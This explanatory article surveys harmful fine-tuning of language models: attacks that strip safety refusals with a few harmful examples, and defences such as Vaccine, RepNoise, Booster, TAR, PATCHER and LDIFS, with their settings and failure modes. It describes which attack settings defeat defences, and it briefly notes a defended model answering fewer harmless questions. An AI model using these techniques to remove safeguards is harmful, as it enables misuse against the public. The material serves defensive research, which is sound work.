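# Defences against harmful fine-tuning before release and during user training, and how they hold up as harmful data rises

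## What harmful fine-tuning is and what a provider can control

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through safety training before release so that they refuse requests for malware, weapons instructions and similar material. Many companies also let customers fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does one job better. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that includes harmful prompts paired with answers that comply with them. It weakens or removes the model's refusals, whether or not the customer intends it.

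Researchers have tried to prevent the loss of safety at two stages. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster change the provider's safety training so that the released model is harder to make harmful through later fine-tuning. LDIFS and Lisa change the fine-tuning on the customer's data. Which of these methods a company can use depends largely on who runs that fine-tuning.

### From upload to deployment

A fine-tuning service works in two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider takes a model that has learnt from a large body of text but has had no safety training, and trains it on alignment data, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers. The provider does this once to produce the aligned model.

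The fine-tuning stage begins when a user uploads a file of n examples. A fraction p of them, called the harmful ratio, are harmful, and the rest are ordinary examples of the user's task. A file of 5,000 examples with p = 0.1 contains 500 harmful ones. The provider trains the aligned model on the whole file, keeps the new model on its own servers, and uses it to answer that user's prompts.

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that users choose only the data. The provider controls the training method, its settings and the deployment, and may filter or alter the user's file. Research on defences generally assumes that filtering alone will not separate the harmful examples from the rest. The survey also allows the file to contain no harmful examples (p = 0), so training on clean data is a special case of the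 same problem.

Some users upload harmful examples on purpose. In the survey, Huang and colleagues imagine a user who does this to frame the provider, which cannot easily deny responsibility because the harmful answers come from its own server. Other users gathered their data from everyday use and did not check it, or could not. Huang and colleagues think careless users are more common, but that a deliberate one could do the provider more damage, up to having the service legally shut down.

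The survey gives two reasons why providers do not usually try to restore a model's safety by repeating its safety training after every customer's job. Alignment datasets tend to be large, so training on them again each time would be expensive, and the extra training might undo some of the improvement the customer wanted.

### What happens during training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a measure of error on the training data: the less probable the model makes the answer in an example, the higher the loss. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the ordinary method of training on prompt and answer pairs, tries to make the total loss as small as possible. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this aim as

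$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the m examples has a standing instruction s (the system prompt), a user message u and a target answer a. Nothing in the formula refers to safety. If the target answers are refusals, training makes refusals more probable; if they comply with harmful requests, the same procedure makes compliance more probable.

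The gradient gives the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. One step looks like this:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t)$$

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient on a small batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole file. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed, which suits a company that must run many separate jobs.

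### The first demonstrations

Harmful fine-tuning can work with very little data. In October 2023 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five epochs, for less than 20 cents. They then tested the model on 330 harmful prompts, none of which overlapped with the training examples, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The ten-example attack on Llama put all ten examples in one batch, so it took five gradient steps.

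Other groups reported similar results within weeks. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 100 harmful examples and one hour on a graphics processor to undo the safety training of eight downloadable models from five organisations. The models still handled ordinary questions well. The training examples were single questions with answers, all in English, yet the effect carried over to longer conversations and to other languages, including French and Chinese. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of a model ten times the size of Qi's Llama to below 1%, with no apparent loss of general performance.

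*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) showed that harmful fine-tuning also worked on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training.) The researchers uploaded 340 harmful examples, with answers written by a weaker model, and could set only the number of epochs. The share of harmful answers on 59 test prompts rose from 6.8% to 94.9%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%. They estimated the total cost, including the time to write prompts, at under 245 US dollars.

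The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 described here used files that contained only harmful examples (p = 1 in the notation above). A real customer's file would mostly contain examples of the customer's own task, so a provider cannot learn from these results how much a small share of harmful examples matters.

### Losing refusals without meaning to

A customer can also damage a model with data that contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. The share of answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. It also rose for Llama-2-7b-Chat, but by less. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

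There are two possible reasons why fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model may forget its earlier safety training as new training overwrites it. Or helpfulness and safety may conflict, because data that rewards helpfulness on every prompt shifts the model away from refusing any.

In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief on the same experiments, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) report that models fine-tuned on the harmful files began to help with kinds of request that the training examples had not covered. They think this suggests that fine-tuning removes the guardrails and exposes existing behaviour rather than teaching new behaviour. They worry that a customer could build an app for schools, assume that the original safety training still holds, and never find out that it does not.

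Later work gives some grounds for thinking that refusals are easy to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two findings that point this way. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which researchers can remove to switch refusals off. If these findings are right, a fairly small change to the weights could be enough to stop a model from refusing.

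The evidence on clean data is mixed. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, report that files with no harmful examples did not effectively break the safety training on any of three tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, found that training an aligned model only on SST2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative, barely changed its tendency to give harmful answers, while training only on harmful examples raised it substantially.

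The type of task probably explains part of the difference. Alpaca and Dolly train a model to follow open-ended instructions, while SST2 trains it to produce a label. This remains a guess, because the groups also used different models and graders. Li and colleagues found in their own 2026 tests that benign examples could still compromise models trained to follow instructions. A provider therefore cannot assume that a file without harmful examples is safe, even if harmful examples are clearly the greater danger.

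### Who controls what

The two stages give the provider different information and different powers.

| | Alignment stage | Fine-tuning stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data the provider sees | Its own alignment data and, for some defences, its own harmful examples; nothing from the user | The user's file, with the harmful examples unmarked, as well as the provider's own data |
| Control of the training run | Full | Full if the provider runs the training; none if users download the weights and train them |
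| Cost of a defence | Once, for all later requests | Again with every request |

When a provider applies an alignment-stage defence, it does not know the user's task, the harmful ratio or the kind of harm in the file. If the defence trains on harmful examples, the survey requires the attack to use different ones, because a test in which the defender already had the attacker's data would prove little. Alignment-stage defences take little compute to run, which is the main reason Huang and colleagues give for putting Booster at this stage.

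A fine-tuning-stage defence changes the training procedure, so it applies only when the provider runs the training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run plain SFT without it. An alignment-stage defence is already in the downloaded weights, but anyone who trains the model themselves can still choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and every other setting that a hosted service would fix.

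A provider that hosts training does not necessarily control it either. Thinking Machines Lab rents out training through Tinker, where customers write the training loop and choose the loss while the company manages the processors. Its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) presents this as the product's main attraction, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar arrangement. Such a provider does not choose the loss, so it cannot add a safety term to it. When choosing a defence, its customers are therefore closer to people who download the weights.

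Most of the research assumes a fully managed service, which OpenAI, where the problem first came to light, is now winding down. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so any damage in them may outlast the service. According to a 2026 post on Tessl's company blog, Google still offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude.

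### The usual test, and a model with no defence

Most experiments on these defences use the same setup. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful prompts with both safe and unsafe answers. Researchers align a model on safe answers, then mix unsafe ones into the training data for an ordinary task at a chosen harmful ratio. SST2 is the most common task. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is harder and takes longer to learn. Some papers add AGNEWS, where the task is to classify news items by topic, and AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

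The outcome is measured by harmful score and task accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Task accuracy, which the papers call finetune accuracy, is the model's score on the user's own task. A defence has to be judged on both, because a model that can no longer do the user's task can still look fairly safe. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested EWC, an older method for reducing forgetting, on SST2 with p = 0.1. EWC lowered the harmful score from 51.6 to 41.8, but it also lowered task accuracy from about 95% to under 12%.

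The harmful score also differs from the measures used in the 2023 demonstrations. Qi's group counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst grade, and Zhan's group relied on human judgement, so percentages from the three kinds of test can't be compared directly.

The same Lisa experiments tested SFT at both stages with no defence, which is the baseline for judging everything else. The researchers used the version of Llama2-7B without Meta's safety training, which let them align it themselves. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples for 20 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of five, for a total of 20,000 steps. With a clean SST2 file, the harmful score was 34.6. When 5% of the file (250 examples) was harmful, the score rose 14.5 points to 49.1.

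The aligned model in this experiment had a high starting score of 34.6, making it much less safe than a commercial provider would presumably accept. The rise in the score is therefore more informative than its absolute level, though a model with more thorough safety training may not show the same rise.

Task accuracy was 95.30% whether the fine-tuning file was clean, 5% harmful or 30% harmful. A provider that checked only accuracy on the customer's sentiment task would have approved all three models. To find the damage, it would have had to test each fine-tuned model with harmful prompts before serving it.

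## Hardening the model before release: Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster

Plain SFT at the alignment stage makes safe answers likely for one setting of the weights, but a customer's fine-tuning then changes those weights. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster modify the safety training to prepare the model for this change, and each is designed to counter a different effect of it.

Testing the aligned model before user training will not show whether the hardening worked. In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues aligned Google's Gemma2-9B in four ways. Before user training, the harmful score was 1.5 with SFT, 0.9 with RepNoise, 0.6 with Vaccine and 0.7 with Booster. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 90% from SST2 and 10% harmful, the scores rose to 64.3 with SFT, 63.6 with RepNoise, 45.0 with Vaccine and 11.2 with Booster.

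In the formulas below, f(w) is the loss on alignment data at weights w, and h(w) is the loss on harmful examples, so a high h(w) means harmful answers are unlikely.

### Vaccine

Vaccine needs only alignment data and no harmful answers. It prepares the model for a shift in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next. Huang and colleagues compared the embeddings of the same alignment prompts before and after user fine-tuning, and found that the embeddings moved further as the harmful ratio rose. They suspect that this shift, which they call harmful embedding drift, makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, because a shifted embedding may no longer carry the right information about the prompt.

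The shift follows directly from the change in the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the output moves by ΔW x. The provider cannot know in advance which shift a customer's file will cause, so Vaccine trains against the worst one of limited size:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ f_{\epsilon}(w)$$

Here ε is a set of vectors, one for each layer, and f_ε is the alignment loss when the training code adds each vector to its layer's output. The inner maximization finds the shift, with total size at most ρ, that makes safe answers least probable. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep safe answers probable despite this shift.

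Finding the exact worst case would require a search at every training step. Vaccine uses a linear approximation instead. For a small shift, the loss changes by roughly the sum of the products of each ε with the matching gradient g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's embedding. This sum is largest when the shift points along the gradient:

$$\epsilon_l^{*}=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|(g_1,\dots,g_L)\|}$$

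The denominator covers all L layers, so one limit applies to their combined shift, and the layers to which the loss is most sensitive shift the most.

Each training step passes the same batch of alignment data through the model twice. The first forward and backward pass gives the gradients g, from which the code computes the worst-case shift. The second pass adds this shift to the layers' outputs and gives the weight gradient that the optimiser uses for an ordinary update. The code computes a new shift for each batch. The procedure closely resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, an older method that perturbs the weights during training to help a model generalise.

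Vaccine's main setting is ρ. When a tenth of the user's examples were harmful, raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score after fine-tuning from 54.4 to 44.2 but also lowered task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Most of the drop in harmful score came above ρ = 1. The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. At ρ = 2, Vaccine reached a harmful score of 49.0 with 93.6% accuracy. Random noise brought the score below 49.0 only at strengths that cut accuracy to under 60%, on a task where guessing would get about half the answers right.

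Vaccine's benefit varied with the user's task. On Llama2-7B, it lowered the harmful score from 52.8 to 42.8 on SST2 and from 67.8 to 54.0 on AlpacaEval, but only from 68.4 to 65.0 on GSM8K. The benefit also depended on how the provider used LoRA. Huang and colleagues normally trained one set of LoRA matrices for alignment, merged it into the model and trained a new set on the user's file. When they continued training the same set instead, Vaccine's advantage over SFT on SST2 fell from 6.8 points to 3.0. Part of the protection therefore depends on a choice made at the fine-tuning stage, which a provider no longer controls once it releases the weights.

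### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues designed RepNoise (*Representation Noising*, 2024) to defend against an attacker who already has the weights and can train them in any way. Like Henderson's group, they think that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place for fine-tuning to expose, so RepNoise tries to remove those abilities. According to Li and colleagues, Vaccine deals with the direction and size of the drift, while RepNoise takes apart the representations that the drift relies on.

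The method needs more data than Vaccine does. Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. The safe answers came from Llama-2-7b-chat, and a classifier checked them. The loss has three terms:

$$L=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on the safe answers, and it keeps the model able to write and to refuse. The ascent term is the loss on the harmful answers with a minus sign, so training raises that loss and makes those answers less probable. The noise term measures how far the embeddings of harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, which is random draws from a normal distribution. If the embeddings were indistinguishable from noise, they would carry no information about the text for later layers to use.

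One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of questions with their safe and harmful answers.
2. Mask the tokens that the two versions share, which are mainly the question, so that the model can still understand what it has to refuse.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on the safe answers.
4. Run the harmful answers through the model. At every layer, draw fresh noise and measure its distance from the embeddings, then measure how well that layer alone would predict the harmful answer.
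5. Average the measurements over the layers, combine the three terms and update the weights. The ascent term enters as a logarithm, because its raw value can grow large enough to swamp the others.

The published settings are α = 1 and β = 0.001. The main text's formula applies β to the ascent term, but the pseudocode applies it to the noise term, so anyone reusing these values needs to check the code first.

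Rosati and colleagues justify the noise term with a theorem. They model fine-tuning as a path from the released weights to harmful ones, and argue that this path is least likely when the embeddings carry the least information about harmful inputs. To prove this, they leave out the randomness of training and treat one term of the underlying model as a constant, though they concede that this term might play a major role. The theorem is therefore better read as motivation for the loss than as a guarantee.

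#### Attacks it withstood

To test RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, all of them harmful, at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008. They measured harmfulness as the average probability, from 0 to 1, with which a classifier labels an answer harmful, so their results are not interchangeable with the harmful score. Across the six attacks, the undefended model ended between 0.47 and 0.74, and the model with RepNoise ended between 0.08 and 0.13. Vaccine gave some protection against the weakest attack, where harmfulness reached 0.28, and almost none against the others.

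In this main test the defence had trained on the same examples as the attack, but a further test with 5,000 examples for the defence and 5,000 different ones for the attack gave nearly the same result, between 0.08 and 0.12. The protection also extended to kinds of harm left out of the defence, such as violence and breaches of privacy, as long as the examples came from BeaverTails.

RepNoise depended on both the noise term and the ascent term in its loss. After the strongest of the six attacks, the full method scored 0.12, compared with 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the ascent term, about the same as with no defence. RepNoise also depended on changing the early layers. When the researchers froze roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers while applying it, even the weakest attack reached 0.73. Freezing the upper layers made little difference.

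It is less clear that RepNoise works by removing information. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful texts from harmless ones using the model's embeddings. At the setting that resisted attacks best, the classifier's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original model, which was not a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. An earlier setting removed more information but resisted attacks less well. The explanation could still be right, because the classifier may detect that a text is harmful without detecting the details needed to write one, but the support for it is weak.

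#### Attacks it failed under

Rosati and colleagues also looked for attacks that would break their defence and found several. Raising the learning rate to 0.0003 with 10,000 examples increased the harmfulness measure to 0.74. Training on 10,000 examples for two epochs instead of one also broke the defence once the learning rate reached 0.00008.

Changing the source of the harmful data did as much damage with far fewer examples. The researchers trained the defended model for 25 epochs on 100 questions from HEx-PHI, the set of harmful prompts that Qi's group had used for testing in 2023. The model scored 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defence lowered the score to 0.01. RepNoise can therefore cover a new source of harmful data if the defender has examples from it beforehand, which a real provider usually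 won't.

The method is also hard to set up. The main results use a defence trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00002. Doubling that learning rate, or training the defence for a second epoch, left the model vulnerable to the strongest of the six attacks, with scores of 0.74 and 0.78. Changing only the random seed, which controls the order of the data and other random choices, from 42 to 7 raised the score under that attack to 0.75. The paper gives conflicting accounts of a third seed. Rosati and colleagues say they left averages over seeds out of the main results because of this sensitivity, so those results describe a favourable run.

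RepNoise had little effect on general benchmarks, but it made the model more cautious. The model fully answered 71% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, down from 88%.

RepNoise also seems to need a model that already refuses harmful requests. On the version of Llama-2-7b without Meta's safety training, it made the model safe at first, but fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples at the middle learning rate raised the harmfulness measure to 0.69, against 0.73 with no defence. This may partly explain why RepNoise did so little in the Gemma2-9B comparison above, where Huang and colleagues did all the alignment themselves.

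### Booster

Booster anticipates the training step itself. Huang and colleagues saw that h(w) falls steeply when an aligned model trains on harmful examples, and rises slightly when it trains on SST2. They therefore looked for weights from which training on harmful examples would make slow progress. The provider needs alignment data and a separate set of harmful examples, and minimises

$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

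The fraction is the gradient of the harmful loss, rescaled to length one. Subtracting α times this fraction from w gives the weights after one simulated harmful fine-tuning step of length α. The square bracket is how much that step would reduce the harmful loss, and λ sets the weight of this reduction relative to the ordinary safety training in f(w).

For a small step, the bracket is approximately α times the length of the gradient of h, so Booster penalises steepness in the harmful loss. It aims for weights at which refusals are likely and the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that harmful examples produce only small gradients.

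A training step needs three gradients. The code computes the gradient of f on a batch of alignment data and the gradient of h on a batch of harmful examples. It then takes the simulated step and computes the gradient of h again at the new point, on the same harmful batch. Writing w′ for the weights after the simulated step, the update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\left(\nabla f(w_t)+\lambda\left[\nabla h(w_t)-\nabla h(w_t')\right]\right)$$

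The optimiser applies this update to the original weights, since the simulated step only serves to obtain the third gradient.

This update only approximates the gradient of the objective. The point w′ depends on w, so the chain rule adds a factor that describes how the direction of the simulated step changes with w. That factor contains second derivatives of h for every pair of weights, which take far too much computation for a large model. Huang and colleagues treat the factor as constant, a common shortcut in meta-learning, the field that trains models to be good starting points for later training. The shortcut introduces little error when α is small, because the difference between the two harmful gradients already reflects how the slope changes along the step, and the omitted part shrinks with the square of α.

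During alignment, the harmful loss rose from 1.58 to 3.92 with plain SFT, as expected of a model learning to refuse, but only to 1.74 with Booster. At the start of user fine-tuning, the Booster model therefore assigns harmful answers a higher probability than the SFT model does, although both refuse in practice. Booster's protection comes from the harmful loss falling slowly during fine-tuning.

#### Results and settings

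The default test used Llama2-7B and 1,000 SST2 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The harmful score was 33.7 after SFT, 32.1 after RepNoise, 28.3 after Vaccine and 8.3 after Booster. Task accuracy was about 93% in all four cases. Booster barely helped on AlpacaEval, where the harmful score was 36.7, compared with 40.7 after SFT.

The default settings are λ = 5, α = 0.1 and 5,000 harmful examples for the simulation. Huang and colleagues varied them one at a time:

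| Setting | Harmful score after user fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Weight of the penalty, λ | 25.6 at 0.1; 5.2 at 20; 23.4 at 50; 77.2 at 100 |
| Length of the simulated step, α | 31.8 at 0; 4.7 at 0.01; 8.3 at 0.1; 72.4 at 0.5; 78.0 at 1 |
| Harmful examples used in hardening | 65.9 with 5; 54.0 with 20; 5.1 with 50; 2.3 with 100; 4.0 with 5,000 |

Badly chosen settings can make Booster leave the model more harmful than no defence would. The harmful score was 33.7 for SFT, which has no defence, but 72.4 for Booster with a step size of α = 0.5 and 54.0 for Booster with only 20 harmful examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that a step as large as 0.5 makes training unstable and no longer resembles the steps of a real attack. Task accuracy stayed above 92% in both cases.

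Fifty harmful examples were enough for a provider, at least when they came from the same collection as the attacker's. The small differences with more examples probably mean little. The default settings gave 8.3 in the main test and 4.0 in the last row of the table, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs.

Tuning λ and α is harder in practice than in these tests. Huang and colleagues found that the best values differ between user tasks, but a provider must fix both before it has seen any user's data. They rightly kept one set of values for their comparison across tasks, but they had used the results of simulated attacks to choose it. A provider would also have to rely on simulated attacks, which may not resemble its customers' files.

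### TAR and the height of the harmful loss

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which appeared about a month before Booster and also simulates harmful fine-tuning during alignment. Reduced to a single simulated step, in the simplification that Huang and colleagues give for comparison, its objective is

$$\tilde f(w)-\lambda\,h\!\left(w-\alpha\nabla h(w)\right)$$

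The first term preserves the model's general abilities, using ordinary data instead of alignment data. The second rewards a high loss on harmful data after the simulated attack, which takes several steps in the full method.

Booster penalises the fall in harmful loss during a simulated attack, while TAR rewards a high harmful loss after it, so the two can rank the same models differently. Suppose the attack lowers one model's harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and another's from 1.7 to 1.6. Booster favours the second model, because its loss fell by only 0.1, while TAR favours the first, because its loss is still 3.0 after the attack.

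Rewarding a high loss is risky because the loss has no upper limit. When Huang and colleagues first tried a term similar to TAR's for Booster, the harmful loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt. They switched to penalising the fall in harmful loss to keep training stable. Their failed attempt shows a difficulty with the approach, not that TAR itself collapses, because TAR has a retain term meant to prevent this kind of damage.

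*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in its tests. In their review of related work, Huang and colleagues cite later studies in which TAR and RepNoise failed under some attacks, and they accept that alignment-stage defences in general may face unanticipated attacks.

### Collapse traps

A defender who can't stop harmful training might try to make the resulting model useless. CTRAP, a 2025 defence, builds a "collapse trap" into the model during alignment, so that further training on harmful examples destroys its general ability to produce language. Training on ordinary data is meant to leave that ability intact.

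Something similar can happen by accident. When Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Alibaba's Qwen models, many attacks ended with harmfulness scores near zero, but they note that scores this low often came from models that had stopped making sense. Halfway through an attack, one defended model was asked whether you can steal corn from the roadside, and it replied that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn".

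Model collapse is a good outcome against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, but it is more awkward for a hosted service. A careless customer whose file contains a few harmful examples could pay for a model that no longer works. Its harmful score would still be very low, because nonsense is rarely harmful. A collapse trap must therefore trigger only at harmful ratios that indicate an attack, not at those found in careless customers' files.

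### Simulating longer attacks

Booster simulates one step of harmful training, but a real fine-tuning job may run for thousands. In June 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and three other institutions presented PATCHER, which simulates hundreds of steps. Their paper, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, focuses mainly on attackers who train all of a model's weights rather than just small LoRA matrices. The researchers argue that existing defences were designed with LoRA in mind.

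PATCHER alternates between attack and defence. In the attack phase, it copies the current model and trains the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps. Subtracting the original weights from those of the copy gives an attack vector δ, the total displacement that the attack caused. In the defence phase, it trains the original model on alignment data for 1,000 steps with the loss

$$\tfrac12\,f(w+\delta)+\tfrac12\,f(w)$$

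The first half keeps the model safe after a shift of δ in its weights, and the second half keeps it safe as released. The cycle then repeats from the improved model, running 15 times in all. Vaccine also trains for safe answers under a disturbance, but it disturbs the embeddings by a small calculated amount, whereas δ comes from an actual run of harmful training.

Using the same δ for 1,000 steps makes the long simulation affordable. It also makes δ out of date, because the model has changed since the attack. The researchers analyse both effects through the relative error σ, which compares the gradient that PATCHER uses with the one that would be ideal against the real attack. If the real attack has T steps and the simulated one is d steps shorter, then for a small learning rate η

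$$\sigma\lesssim\eta\,(aT+bd)$$

where a and b are constants that describe how fast the gradients change and how large they are relative to each other. A longer simulation shrinks the term with d. Reusing δ for k steps adds an error proportional to η²k, which is small when the learning rate is small. The term with T remains even when the two attacks have equal length, so the guarantee weakens as attacks get longer. The derivation also assumes that the provider simulates the attack with the attacker's own data and learning rate.

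The main experiments trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 GSM8K problems. Another language model graded the answers to three sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst grade, averaged over five runs.

| Safety training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
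| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER clearly did best, while Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than plain SFT, which contradicts the results in their original papers. Training all the weights may defeat defences that work against LoRA. The base model, task and grading were also different. The three methods were implemented by a competitor, and at least one of them is known to fail badly when its settings are wrong. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that results obtained with LoRA may not carry over to people who download a model.

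As the theory predicts, PATCHER protected poorly with 50 simulated steps and much better with 300, after which the gains levelled off. Refreshing the attack vector every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 also helped, lowering the AdvBench figure from 18.2 to 8.8.

Like RepNoise, PATCHER worked best against familiar data, and simulating more attack steps did not fix this. Its simulated attacks used BeaverTails. When the test attack used PKU-SafeRLHF instead, the AdvBench figure was 37.1, compared with 70.4 for SFT. With Toxic-DPO, it was 71.4 compared with 76.1, so PATCHER gave almost no protection.

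### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine disturbs the embeddings of alignment data, and Booster simulates a step on harmful data, so a provider can use both in the same training run. Huang and colleagues did this by replacing f(w) in Booster's objective with Vaccine's worst-case loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ f_{\epsilon}(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

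The shift ε does not appear in the square bracket, so the worst case is the same as in Vaccine alone. Each training step takes four gradient calculations, two on alignment data and two on harmful examples.

A test of Vaccine and Booster together used only 500 alignment examples, a tenth of the usual number, and user files of 500 to 2,500 examples. The average harmful score was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the two together, and task accuracy was 0.7 points lower with the combination than with Booster alone. The combination had a lower harmful score than Booster at every file size, but with the largest files its score was still 68.7, against 71.8 for Booster. Adding Vaccine seems to improve on Booster a little without changing the kind of protection a provider gets.

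In a second test, reported in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the two methods protect different things. They aligned Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, Booster or both, then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples. They measured how often each model still refused and used OpenAI's moderation service to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The combined model gave the least harmful answers, scoring 0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. Booster alone refused most often, at 50%, against 30% for Vaccine and 20% for the combination. They suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content milder, while Booster mainly preserves refusals.

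There is very little evidence for this. The researchers tested each method once on ten prompts, so 50% and 20% mean five refusals and two. When they repeated the combined defence with identical settings, the model refused four prompts instead of two. They calculate that the difference between five and two is not statistically significant, and say they observed a pattern but did not establish an effect.

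Even a larger version of the study would have two limitations. Akram and colleagues included no model aligned with plain SFT, so their results allow comparisons between the defences but don't show whether any of them helped. They also set Booster's λ to 0.001, while Huang and colleagues used 5 and found much weaker protection at 0.1. If the two implementations scale the penalty in the same way, Booster may have had almost no influence on training and contributed little to the refusals that the "Booster" model kept. The trend for Vaccine was more consistent. As ρ rose from 0.5 to 4, the moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, though not at every step and again with only ten prompts.

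## Constraining training on user data: LDIFS and Lisa

A hardened model has to withstand whatever training comes later, but a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can also limit how far the customer's file moves the model. LDIFS and Lisa both add to the training loss a penalty that grows with the model's distance from a reference model. LDIFS measures this distance in the model's features, while Lisa measures it in the weights and also trains on alignment data at regular intervals. Neither method removes anything from the file, so the model still trains on any harmful examples in it.

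### LDIFS and forgetting in image models

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, developed LDIFS to stop image models from forgetting. They worked mainly with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images and can recognise a wide range of things. When they fine-tuned CLIP on one narrow task, such as classifying satellite photographs, it became worse at unrelated tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. They call this concept forgetting.

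To measure forgetting, they trained a simple linear classifier on the model's features for another task and compared its accuracy before and after fine-tuning. They tried six existing fine-tuning methods on ten tasks and found forgetting with all six.

The method that forgot least, called L2SP, penalises the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that weights were the wrong thing to measure, because two models with very different weights can still give similar outputs. They applied the penalty to the features instead:

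$$L_{\text{LDIFS}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\Phi_{w}(x_i)-\Phi_{w_0}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

Here x₁ to x_N are the inputs in the fine-tuning data, w is the current weights and w₀ is the weights before fine-tuning. Φ stands for the features, which are the same kind of thing as the embeddings that Vaccine disturbs. The setting λ controls how much staying close to the original model matters relative to fitting the task. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 and used 10, which generally gave the best accuracy on held-out data from the task.

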